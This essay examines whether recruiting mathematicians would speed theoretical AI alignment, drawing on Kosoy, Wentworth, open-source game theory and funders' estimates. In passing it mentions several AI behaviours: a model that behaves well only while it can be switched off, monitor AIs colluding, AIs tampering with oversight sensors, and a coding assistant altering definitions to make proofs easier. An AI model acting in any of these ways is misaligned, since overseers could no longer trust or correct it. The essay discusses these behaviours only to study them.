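# Are mathematicians the bottleneck for theoretical AI alignment?

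## The case for recruiting mathematicians to alignment theory

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Much of the research is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for misbehaviour, change the training and look again. Theoretical alignment research instead uses definitions, mathematical models and proofs. Even in ordinary machine learning, a model can do well on its training examples and still act unsafely in a different setting. This worry motivates *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Theory can help because a theorem holds in every setting that meets its assumptions, including settings nobody thought to test.

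Agent foundations is the part of theoretical alignment that seeks a mathematical account of what an agent, a goal and a belief are. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, written for applicants to the MATS training programme, describes the hope as a "robust mathematical description" of systems that behave like agents, and eventually AI agents whose alignment somebody can prove. One research programme with this aim is the learning-theoretic agenda, created by Vanessa Kosoy, who took a degree in mathematics and then spent years as an algorithm engineer. It builds on the mathematics of learning and computation, which covers how much data and computing time a learner needs and under what conditions it succeeds at all.

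Kosoy says this work goes slowly because too few people do it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, says something similar about the whole field, though he wants physicists.

### What it means for a program to have a goal

A sample question gives the flavour of the work. People say that a chess program "wants" to win. What would make that true, mathematically?

Will Petillo interviewed Kosoy in 2023, and she told him that the subject became convincing to her once she saw that values could be written as a utility function and an agent as an optimiser of that function. Spelled out, the idea runs as follows. A utility function U gives a number to every possible history of what the program observes and does. Let π be the program, let e range over the environments it might find itself in, and let w(e) be the weight, or prior probability, of each. The program's expected utility is then

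V(π, U) = Σ w(e) · E[U | π acts in e],

summed over all the environments. A first attempt at a definition: π has the goal U if no other program achieves a higher V.

The attempt fails because trivial choices of U make any program optimal. If U is zero for every history, every program is optimal and therefore has that goal, including one that does nothing. If U is 1 for the histories in which each action is exactly the one π would have taken, and 0 for the rest, π is optimal whatever it does. A natural repair is to add two requirements. π must do much better on U than most programs would, which rules out the first example. U must also be a good deal shorter to write down than π, which rules out the second, because that U has to contain a description of π. Anyone who wants to prove things about goals must still settle which language to measure length in and which prior to weight by.

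AIXI, a famous model due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, runs the definition in the other direction. It starts from a given reward and a prior that favours simpler environments, and takes the best possible behaviour. As Kosoy explained to Petillo, no algorithm can compute AIXI, and it assumes that the outside world is simpler than the agent. It is also not safe in any way, since somebody would still have to supply the right utility function.

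The learning-theoretic agenda starts from AIXI and classical reinforcement learning theory (the study of how a program learns from reward) and tries to add what they lack. This includes a prior rich enough to describe the world yet simple enough for an efficient algorithm to learn, and a way to write goals about things the agent cannot observe directly. In a talk that the University of Sydney announced for November 2025, Kosoy took up a third problem, which is that outside toy problems, almost every real phenomenon is too complex to fall within the hypotheses a learner can effectively consider. In her view, the two standard ways of coping with this have substantial shortcomings. A person could work on any of these three problems for a year without waiting for progress on the others.

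### Bottlenecks and marginal value

A field's bottleneck is the input that would raise its output most if it were increased while the other inputs stayed the same. Calling mathematicians the bottleneck therefore means that one more mathematician would add more than one more supervisor or one more grant. This could be false even if the field depends completely on mathematicians, because an additional one might add nothing.

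Suppose a hypothetical research group has ten problems, money to pay six newcomers, and enough senior time to supervise four. Each newcomer takes one problem. If the group has found two suitable mathematicians, a third adds a whole project, so mathematicians are the bottleneck. Once it has four, a fifth adds little because nobody has time to read their drafts. If a new supervisor arrives with room for two more, the group can grow to six before money becomes the bottleneck, and an eleventh problem would not help at any stage.

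Real inputs are less rigid than those in the example. An unusually independent newcomer needs hardly any supervision. Kosoy, for example, worked on her own ideas in her free time and posted them online before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that pioneered the field, offered to pay her. Still, if a field needs more theorists in this sense, it must have problems, money and supervision that are going unused because there are too few people to use them.

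### Kosoy's argument

Her argument starts with the limits of experiment. An experimenter who measures a trend in today's AI systems without explaining it has no warning of when the trend will break, or when engineers will switch to a different kind of algorithm. In most engineering, such a surprise ruins a product, but Kosoy is worried about systems that could cause human extinction, leaving nobody to correct the first failure. She offered Petillo a comparison with climate science. Forecasters disagree about how many degrees of warming to expect, but physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. In AI, she thinks, there is at best the equivalent of a correlation. She also wants experiments, preferably ones that theorists have asked for, but theorists can study algorithms in the meantime because algorithms are mathematical objects.

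The second step deals with policy. Kosoy argues that even if governments slow the development of dangerous AI, this only provides more time, which should be used for theory. She called theory the key "practically in any world". She made the same case while recruiting in January 2026, when she presented her agenda as the way to use that time.

Kosoy's argument is weaker than it may seem, because it assumes that dangerous AI is decades away or that policy can delay it long enough to build the theory. In 2023 she expected multiple decades before AI posed a risk to human survival. MIRI expected much less and had turned towards policy for that reason. Theory is a good use of any years that policy gains, but if policy fails and dangerous AI comes soon, the world may need a theory that nobody has had time to build.

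Kosoy's *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023) makes theory one stage of a larger plan, which she calls conservative. Everybody stops work on making AI more capable, as far as possible. Theorists then develop the mathematics of intelligent agents until they can propose alignment methods with high confidence. Researchers test the theory in ways that do little harm if it is wrong, returning to the mathematics when a test fails and moving to more ambitious tests when one succeeds. Finally, they deploy an AI system that can defend against dangerous ones. Kosoy says the main way the plan could fail is that capabilities research continues and produces unaligned AI first. She also says that the theoretical stage has "a long way to go".

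The rival plan, which Kosoy calls incrementalist and attributes to the more safety-conscious AI companies, is to find a new capability by any means, align the new design, check the result and repeat. Kosoy objects that news of a capability leaks to careless developers before anyone has aligned it. She also argues that nobody can yet measure alignment well enough to carry out the check, and that an AI system that understood its situation might behave well only while people could switch it off. She adds that progress may come in jumps that make methods which worked on the last design useless on the next.

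Much of this is an argument for caution, which does not require mathematics. A commenter on *AI Alignment Metastrategy* argued that one could go slowly and still rely on machine learning, computer science and psychology, and that a precise notion of agency might not help anyone build a system that does what people like. Kosoy responds to this kind of doubt in a footnote, saying that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt at the theory before trying something else. That supports having more people work on the theory, but it does not show how many are needed or whether they would succeed.

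In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application for her small group CORAL, Kosoy says the finished theory could be used to analyze rigorously how unaligned agents could be a threat, and to prove formally that a given alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. She described to Petillo several ways to apply the theory to real systems. Theorists might design new algorithms that they understand from the start. They might combine the theory of agents with a future theory of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. Or engineers might work by analogy, as they already do with deep Q-learning, a practical technique modelled on a simpler algorithm that has a mathematical theory.

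Only the last step concerns recruitment. Asked what would bring theory and experiment closer together, Kosoy told Petillo that "we just need more theorists" and that this was the bottleneck in practice. She also said that marginal effort should go to theory, so she was using "bottleneck" in roughly the sense defined above. By January 2026 she had written that her agenda had many directions that researchers could start on immediately and advance in parallel, but that it lacked researchers. The interview left the premise about parallel work implicit, but the conclusion depends on it. If each result had to build on the one before, a tenth mathematician would spend most of the time waiting.

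She was recruiting for PIBBSS, a summer fellowship where she would be a mentor, and her requirements narrow the claim considerably. She expected a typical applicant to be a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics or computer science. She did not require formal credentials, but applicants needed a strong background in mathematics and research experience that included proving original theorems of some substance. They also had to be at least considering alignment research as a long-term career. She strongly preferred people who had done academic writing, such as a publication or a preprint. Knowledge of the fields on her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* was an advantage. The list is demanding and includes Watanabe's book on algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory.

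The work was more modest than the entry requirements. A fellow would choose a project from Kosoy's list, typically an existing idea in the agenda, and write a more detailed or rigorous account of it than any that existed, perhaps proving some basic results along the way. A paid place at CORAL afterwards depended partly on funding. In Kosoy's argument, then, the shortage is not of mathematicians in general but of people who can already do mathematical research, care enough about alignment to consider staying, and will start on a problem she has chosen.

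### Wentworth's argument

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth complains that most people in the field are streetlighting, his term for working on problems because they are easy. The term refers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Wentworth takes this failure as given and tries to explain it.

His main explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two imaginary computer science graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He produces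 some small, tangible results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Neither acts stupidly, but the field keeps Bob and loses Alice. After this happens enough times, the field consists mostly of people working on whatever yields visible output.

Selection does not explain why individual newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has had time to reward them, so Wentworth adds a second model, which he calls "flinching away". Carol is also working on latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it, and briefly wonders whether there is a solution that does not depend on the sensors at all. Wentworth considers this the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards by saying that she is making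 a simplifying assumption, that the easier version will be useful at the margin, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks it is pointless to argue with these reasons, because she flinched before she came up with them.

Under both models, the remedy is people who can see where to begin. Someone who can make progress on a hard problem does not flinch from it and has results to show when a grant comes up for renewal. Wentworth says he has met such people, most notably physicists, and he has in mind the attendees of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He blames the shortage on recruitment through university effective-altruism clubs, which bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He estimates that the work requires roughly the skill of a "physics postdoc". He has tried training people who lacked that skill and concluded that nothing replaces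 years of technical study.

So Wentworth is asking for physicists. He thinks a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, does not give comparable general skill. The essay does not say how mathematicians compare, but he comes closest to answering in a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*. There he explained that he had chosen physics postdocs less for raw intelligence than for their large stock of applied mathematical tools. People usually start making progress on the hard parts, he wrote, by noticing an analogy with something they know and borrowing the tools that work there. Self-study could in principle supply most of that knowledge, if the student stayed motivated. (Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree.) By this standard, an applied mathematician who has worked across several subjects might qualify more easily than a specialist in one branch of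 algebra.

The selection model is plausible, and the selection it describes would occur in any field where output is easier to measure than value. But we can't conclude from it alone that the easy problems are the wrong ones, as Wentworth concedes. One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting was sensible attention to what researchers can actually solve, and accused him of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in the MATS programme. The researcher Leo Gao objected that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment the poor work is also the work that spreads. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. He wrote that it might plausibly handle the core problems with about ten times more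 time than there seemed to be, which would make time the scarce input for that line of research.

The claim about physicists has the weakest support. It rests on Wentworth's impressions of people he has met and taught, and those who attend a conference on alignment theory are a self-selected group who already like the subject. Nobody in the exchange compared physicists with mathematicians of similar seniority on the same problem.

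### Kosoy's reply, and where the two part

Kosoy mostly agreed with him in the same discussion. Commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, she wrote that the broad goals of agent foundations are "load-bearing for any serious approach to AI alignment". Like him, she wanted a separate community with its own organisations, conferences and training, and she put the necessary skill at about the level of a doctorate or above. She has a strong background in physics and granted that physics teaches people to connect mathematics with the real world, but she did not think such a background was necessary. She said her own programme had considerable room for strong mathematicians who are good at making progress on nearly concrete problems, even if they contribute little to the conceptual and philosophical side.

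Both of them believe, then, that alignment has a difficult core that the popular experimental work mostly fails to reach, that people with research-level technical skill can make progress on it, and that too few such people are trying. Both arguments for recruitment depend on all three claims.

Wentworth and Kosoy disagree about what a newcomer has to bring. Wentworth's recruits face an informal problem and must find their own place to begin, so he values breadth, and on his account more recruits of the usual kind would add very little. Kosoy's recruits can start from a question she has already made nearly precise, and above all need to be able to prove things. If she is right, the pool of useful people is much larger, since it includes mathematicians with no taste for philosophy, but they all depend on somebody who can do the philosophical part and has time to share it. One reader of Wentworth's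 essay, a physics doctoral student and so close to the kind of person he was looking for, commented that they had no concrete research ideas yet but might start to have some after working on the problem "with somebody for a bit".

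## Whether alignment problems can be handed to mathematicians

Kosoy's recruits start from a question that someone else has made nearly precise. That person turns an informal worry about AI into a mathematical statement, but may leave out whatever made the worry serious. A mathematician then tries to prove or refute the statement, and may get stuck or publish a proof with a gap. Finally, someone checks that the answer still applies to the original worry. They may have nothing to check it against, because a referee can confirm that a proof is valid without knowing whether its definitions describe any AI system.

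*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an invitation to mathematicians new to the field, gives a small example of proving the wrong statement. An AI tool for proving inequalities returns a correct formal proof of a weaker inequality than the one the user had in mind, so checking the proof again would not help.

Levine's invitation contains eight open problems, and his public repository, Math for AI Safety (MAIS), holds many more. The first, MAIS-01, comes from logic and game theory. It is among the best-posed problems in this area, so it is a good test of how much a mathematician can do without taking a view on AI.

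### Two programs that can read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting gives a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 0.

The players can also be computer programs that read each other's source code before they move. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can safely cooperate with its twin, but one extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect. FairBot instead searches for a proof, in a standard system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true things about programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects,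 so no opponent can exploit it.

Bárász and colleagues proved in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Their proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can encode them as numbers, and PA has sentences about numbers. Write □φ for the sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of φ". Löb's theorem is then

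if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Löb showed that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves □φ → φ, which means "if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true", only when PA already proves φ. Taking φ to be the false equation 0 = 1 gives Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. This reasoning uses only the source code, so PA can carry it out and prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

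### How long the proofs must be

FairBot as described may search forever. A practical version, FairBotₖ, stops after trying every proof of up to k symbols. If k is too small, two copies find no proof and both defect, so the question is how large k has to be.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem shows where the length comes from. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence ψ that PA can prove equivalent to □ψ → φ. The rest of the argument has five steps.

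1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then □ψ → φ is provable, and so is □ψ, because PA can verify any given proof. Hence φ is provable. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By hypothesis PA proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
3. That implication is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ.
4. PA can verify this proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give φ.

Step 4 requires a second proof that the first one exists, and the second is generally longer. Suppose a proof system S has a k-symbol proof of □P → P. In MAIS-01, Levine asks for the smallest F(k, |P|), where |P| is the length of P, such that S must also have a proof of P with at most F(k, |P|) symbols. A polynomial upper bound with explicit constants would already be useful. Levine also asks for an explicit threshold for k above which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. A logician could start on this without having any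 opinion about AI. As a first exercise, Levine suggests programming a bounded proof search for two simple agents in a weak system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

Even the purely mathematical part has gone wrong once. The alignment researcher Andrew Critch recalls in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that people told him they expected bounded agents to cooperate, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious. He wrote one, and a logic journal published it in 2019. In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking the problem that became MAIS-01. Critch then corrected the hypothesis.

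*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem for one concrete system, PA with names for the two moves, and a computer has checked the proof. Earlier work assumed that verifying an n-symbol proof takes a number of symbols proportional to n. The paper proves a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and shows that this is enough for FairBotₖ to cooperate with itself when k is large enough.

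They did not compute how large k must be, so Levine's request for a number is still open. The answer could be absurdly large. To take invented figures, if the proof to be verified had log₂ k symbols and verifying n symbols took n¹⁶ symbols, the verification would fit into k symbols only once k passed about 2¹⁰⁸, or roughly 3 × 10³².

The same group settled another question that Critch and two co-authors had posed in 2022. The question was what happens when FairBotₖ plays its mirror image, which defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping the names of the moves throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves, and since no opponent can exploit FairBotₖ, it defects while its mirror image cooperates. This is ordinary, rather elegant mathematics,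 and it was possible because the question had already been stated precisely.

### What a solution would leave open

An explicit threshold would guarantee that two particular programs cooperate if their source code is known and their search limit k is large enough. The search would still be impractical because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with k. Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs do because running them was infeasible. The guarantee also would not apply directly to today's AI agents, which are large neural networks, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much remains to be done before the theory applies to realistic systems.

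Real agents also rarely see each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs only a partial signal about which opponent they faced, and had each cooperate if it was confident enough that the opponent deserved it. When the required confidence was 80% and the signals were based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 48%. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

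Cooperation may not even be desirable. If a company uses one AI system to report on another's misbehaviour, cooperation between the two is collusion against the company. Levine mentions this danger, and it is the main concern of Duclaux and colleagues. The same theorem applies whether or not cooperation is desirable, so somebody has to decide which agents should be able to read each other, and that decision is not part of MAIS-01.

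### A problem without an agreed statement

Nobody has found the answer to MAIS-01, but with counterlogicals, people do not even agree on what an answer would have to look like. A counterlogical is a claim about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent that weighs its options seems to need such claims, since it has to consider what would happen if it took each one. But if the agent is a deterministic program, the option it takes is a mathematical fact about its code, and the statement that it takes any other option is mathematically false. In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so if a program in fact cooperates, "if it defects, it wins a million" and "if it defects, it loses a million" are both true.

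Suppose two identical programs cooperate in the game above and get 2 points each. What the first would have got by defecting depends on what we hold fixed. If we change only its move, the second program still cooperates and the first gets 3, so defecting looks better. If we keep the programs identical, the second defects too and the first gets 0. A mathematician could formalise either answer and prove theorems about it, but the theorems would not settle which facts an agent should hold fixed.

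A commenter in the 2026 forum discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* called counterlogicals "nonexistent objects" and argued that even listing the properties they should have requires philosophical progress. The commenter thought progress was possible, but only if somebody formalised the problem in a tractable way that kept some relevance to AI. A working mathematician who occasionally thinks about these questions agreed. Before there is an agreed list, mathematicians can still help by showing that a proposed set of properties is contradictory or that something trivial satisfies it, just as a utility of zero everywhere satisfies the naive definition of a goal.

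### Neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, argues in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) that this sort of difficulty affects the whole field. Scientists look for a theory that fits their observations of a phenomenon, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and those theorems need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand powerful agents, which are real, by almost entirely mathematical methods, but nobody is sure yet which mathematical objects are the right ones.

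Altair sees no use for experiments in this work because powerful agents do not exist yet, building one as a test would be too dangerous, and current AI models do not show the phenomenon in question. Altair compares the subject to the theory of computation, where people understood much about quantum computing before they built quantum computers.

A long reply to Altair's essay criticised the comparison. The critic wrote that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that we hear about the exceptions because they are interesting. The critic also suggested that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and argued that because humans and current AI models are agents to some degree, there is little reason to trust a theory about future machines if it explains neither. Another reader defended Altair with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, including information theory,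 Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. The critic answered that experiments had refined the successful ideas afterwards.

The critic has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether problems can be handed over. The list of examples shows that thought alone can produce good definitions. But a mathematician who receives a definition from Altair has to know whether it is the right one, and Altair offers no test for that except the judgement of people already in the field.

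Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another theorist, is more pessimistic. Someone in the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalled that around 2012 to 2014 MIRI used to say alignment was less a programming problem than a mathematical one. Benson-Tilsen wanted to go further, towards philosophy, and described the work as a partly introspective investigation of the core theory of mind. He does not think it is feasible to point people at the parts of the problem that matter. In his experience, people are not inclined to stay with an unresolved question for years, keep their basic ideas provisional and still make cumulative progress, though he allowed that he might be deluded about this. His examples of the right temperament, Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze, are both mathematicians, so mathematical training evidently does not rule out this rare way of working.

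Kosoy's division of labour, in which some people formulate the problems and others prove the theorems, is the obvious reply to Benson-Tilsen. The work on FairBot is good evidence for her view, since one group of researchers posed exact questions and another answered several of them. But formulating the problems may be the harder part. A mathematician who had completed the MATS programme wrote in a Manifund funding proposal, *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, that the field seemed to be held up more by finding good definitions and conjectures than by proving the conjectures.

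Producing problems in bulk is now easy. Anthropic's model Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of them for Levine in one night, and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. But plausible relevance is a weak test, and nobody can yet rely on a machine to translate ideas into formal statements. The applicant on Manifund had seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and planned to write every definition and statement by hand. Garg (2026) divides the work the same way in *EconCSLib*, a project for research in economics and computation, where software checks the proofs and people, with some AI help, check that the formal statements match what the papers claim.

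Even a sound formulation can lose some of a problem's relevance to alignment. Levine's second problem, MAIS-02, is to determine how many experiments on an agent's choices are needed to reconstruct its model of cause and effect. The problem assumes that the agent performs nearly as well as possible and that its utility function is known. In alignment, the agent's goal is often what people want to discover, and Levine points out that nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone without further assumptions. A solution would still be useful, but a mathematician with no interest in the conceptual side could solve MAIS-02 completely without questioning the assumption that the utility function is known. Kosoy's plan therefore works only if the person who posed a problem also examines the solution closely.

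### Recruiting for raw ability

Another way to test the claim is to introduce very able people to alignment and see what they do. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, an organiser in France described trying this in about 2022 with the Von Neumann Symposium, which focused on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The organiser sought out medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure in Paris, selecting mainly for intellect.

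The organiser concluded that pure intelligence "doesn't work". The people who did well in the field over the long term were motivated, had often come through effective altruism, had read the *Sequences* (Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning), and were willing to put their work online. They were not the top students. The ML4Good training camps therefore select on several indicators rather than on intelligence alone.

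This is informative about motivation but weak evidence about ability. The organiser gave no figures for how many people attended or stayed, and there was no comparison group. The recruits were also very young, as the organiser admitted, whereas Wentworth had asked for roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. Someone who had evidently worked in the same circles replied that they had found no doctoral students for alignment, but had not tried to. They also worried that recruiting only people who were already motivated might fill the field with the wrong people. The organiser believed that legislation and companies' safety policies had done far more than alignment theory to reduce risk, and so might not have counted someone who produced good theory as much of a success.

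The organiser's other example was Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing who spent a period at OpenAI working on safety. The organiser thought this work had not really helped, because it applied familiar techniques from a previous field, which Wentworth calls streetlighting. Aaronson himself described the work fairly modestly in a November 2022 lecture, saying that his main project so far was a statistical watermark, a hidden signal in a language model's choice of words that would let someone later detect that the model had written a text. Watermarking is a precise problem with a useful solution, but it is closer to cryptography than to the question of what an AI system is trying to do. The project shows that an able theorist can produce something quickly when the problem is clear. It is much weaker evidence of how Aaronson would have done on a central problem in alignment,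 and as the organiser conceded, it is a single case.

### What Terence Tao might lack

The extreme version of the proposal is to recruit Terence Tao, often described as the best mathematician alive. Yudkowsky has argued that one cannot pay famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He says they made their names in fields where good results are easy to tell from bad, and may do worse in alignment, where that is hard.

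In *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, a forum user distinguished the speed, memory and pattern recognition that intelligence tests measure from what the user called consistency of world model, the ability to build deep models over many years, notice small contradictions in them and find the point on which a problem turns. The user gave Tao and John von Neumann as examples of the first ability and Einstein as an example of the second. Roughly, the first helps a person come up with ideas and the second helps them reject bad ones. The user guessed that rejecting bad ideas is the scarcer skill in alignment but may be partly teachable, and asked what would become of a motivated 20-year-old Tao with good mentors. The one reply mostly proposed a different way of dividing intelligence from wisdom. Neither post contained evidence about how mathematicians perform.

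In an older exchange on the same subject, one participant thought alignment research was very close to existing mathematics, theoretical computer science and physics, and that the best people might be a thousand times more productive than the average researcher. He or she added that the most famous mathematicians are famous for inventing new domains of thought. The other participant believed that good alignment work needs a strong interest in philosophical questions, which a career in pure mathematics does not select for. This second participant eventually conceded that mathematical genius might correlate quite highly with being a great alignment researcher, but doubted that someone who had spent a whole career on pure mathematics could apply that genius to alignment.

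They still disagreed most about whether anyone could judge a trial. The sceptic thought alignment researchers could recognise promise in a newcomer's early ideas, much as a professor of English can recognise writing talent, though assessing and advising the newcomer would take up their scarce time. The other participant found it laughable that a field with no agreed approach might turn Tao away as a poor fit. This objection has some force, but if nobody can recognise good work in alignment, nobody can say with confidence that Tao would succeed either. A mathematician in the 2026 discussion said that Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, has left to work on safety at OpenAI. His case may soon provide some evidence.

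## Whether more theorists would speed up alignment

Even assuming that mathematicians can do the work and that someone has suitable problems for them, one more mathematician would add very little if theorists cannot share the work, if the theory does not apply to the AI systems that companies build, or if it arrives too late. Since 2025, an AI system may also be able to prove the same theorems in a few hours.

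### Researchers who do not stack

Nate Soares, who led MIRI for years, argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people will not finish the job in a quarter of the time. In his experience, anyone with enough vision to pursue a promising direction pursues a new one. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another early alignment theorist, do not speed up each other's research. Wentworth does not speed up either of them, and Kosoy's work does not overlap with any of theirs. Soares thinks that assistants and like-minded colleagues can perhaps double a leader's speed. He tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to pursue the same direction, but none worked.

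In his deliberately crude model, every leader's approach would work, but only after thirty years of study. However many leaders join, the first solution still comes thirty years after the first leader started.

Real approaches differ in length, as Soares grants, and this can matter a good deal. Suppose that n leaders start together and that each approach takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely and independent of the others. The expected wait for the quickest is then

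10 + 40/(n + 1) years,

which is 30 years for one leader and 18 for four, though it never falls below 10. Some approaches may also never work. If each has an independent 5% chance, four leaders have about a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. So people who don't stack still improve the odds, especially if their ideas are unlike those already in the field.

Kosoy claims that her agenda has many parallel directions, but she has a different kind of recruit in mind than Soares does. He had trouble combining people who could lead, whereas her recruits start on a project from her list. He mentions one of her collaborators as an exception to his rule. Both could be right, with his doubling as the limit. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n people need s + (1 − s)/n of the time one person needs. With s at one half, four people take 62.5% of the time, and no number of people can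 get below 50%. A reader asked Soares whether anybody had tried to estimate this share for alignment. Kosoy must believe it is small for her agenda.

One could find out by following Kosoy's recruits for two or three years. If several of them prove results on separate problems, and Kosoy or the others use those results in later work, their efforts add up. If the strongest leave to start their own agendas, or everyone waits for Kosoy to settle a definition, Soares is right that they don't. After MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, someone helping the team find a new home wrote in the discussion of MIRI's announcement that its members had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or an agenda. This is weak evidence for Soares's view, but the team's members were established researchers, not mathematicians new to the field.

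### Theory and the systems that companies build

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who went on to work on alignment at OpenAI, complained in 2023 that hardly anybody was working on the problem. He guessed that there were 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. He wanted more people to join them, specifically excellent machine learning researchers. He argued that basically all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected progress in alignment to come the same way. He was very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory would solve the problem.

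Aschenbrenner did not object to conceptual thinking itself. He admired a project that began with the general idea that people will not be able to supervise models more capable than themselves, and that a test of a model's honesty should therefore not depend on their supervision. The researchers then tried such a test on existing models.

The record of deep learning is good evidence about how to make AI systems capable, but it may be a poor guide to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, a founder of Resolution, a new alignment research non-profit with an emphasis on theory, explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast. While DeepMind was developing its Go program AlphaGo, one version seemed superhuman when playing itself, but a human then beat it easily. The engineers changed something and tried again. Mistakes of this kind produce a weak system, which somebody eventually notices, whereas a mistake in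 aligning a superhuman system might produce one that takes over, leaving no chance to try again.

Irving's reply explains why we would want a theory, but it doesn't show that theorists can tell a good one from a bad one. A critic of Wentworth's essay pressed this point, suggesting that physicists do well partly because experiments reveal which of their theories are wrong. Physicists lack such experiments for string theory, and they still argue over whether it deserves funding. The critic also complained that the agendas of Kosoy, Wentworth and others seemed "entirely insensitive" to the fact that current AI systems are language models with reinforcement learning added.

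An interpretability researcher answered that research on language models runs into the same conceptual questions. Activity linked to deception inside a model might mean that the model is planning to deceive, or only that it is thinking about someone else's deception. To tell these apart, a researcher first has to work out what deception is. Kosoy told Petillo that she also wants the theory to cover humans, because she may need it to describe an AI system that learns what people value. These are good reasons to look for general concepts, but a theorist who finds some still needs a way to check them.

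Experiments can do part of the checking, as they have in Irving's own field. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who tested debate by having people argue over physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop them, until she found one she could not stop. A dishonest debater could present an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it, and the honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere. According to Irving, this problem is easy to write down as a mathematical model, but nobody has a good solution. Aschenbrenner could fairly point out that an experiment found the problem, but theorists can now work on it too, and the experiment has already shown that it is relevant.

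### Open Philanthropy's estimate

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the value of the theoretical research MIRI called highly reliable agent design. This research tried to describe completely and from first principles how an agent should reason and decide. One topic was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent has no time to prove.

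Dewey estimated the chance that, if this research reached maturity, it would significantly help people build aligned AI around the time advanced AI became possible. He put the chance at about 20% if researchers had done little other alignment work, and at about 10% after accounting for alternative approaches. His preferred alternative was training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

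Dewey had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and he counted AIXI among the failures. Few AI researchers supported MIRI's work either. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and they mostly saw little potential in the work for reducing risk. Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used. He named Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful basic theory. Dewey didn't treat popularity as decisive, since he believed MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up.

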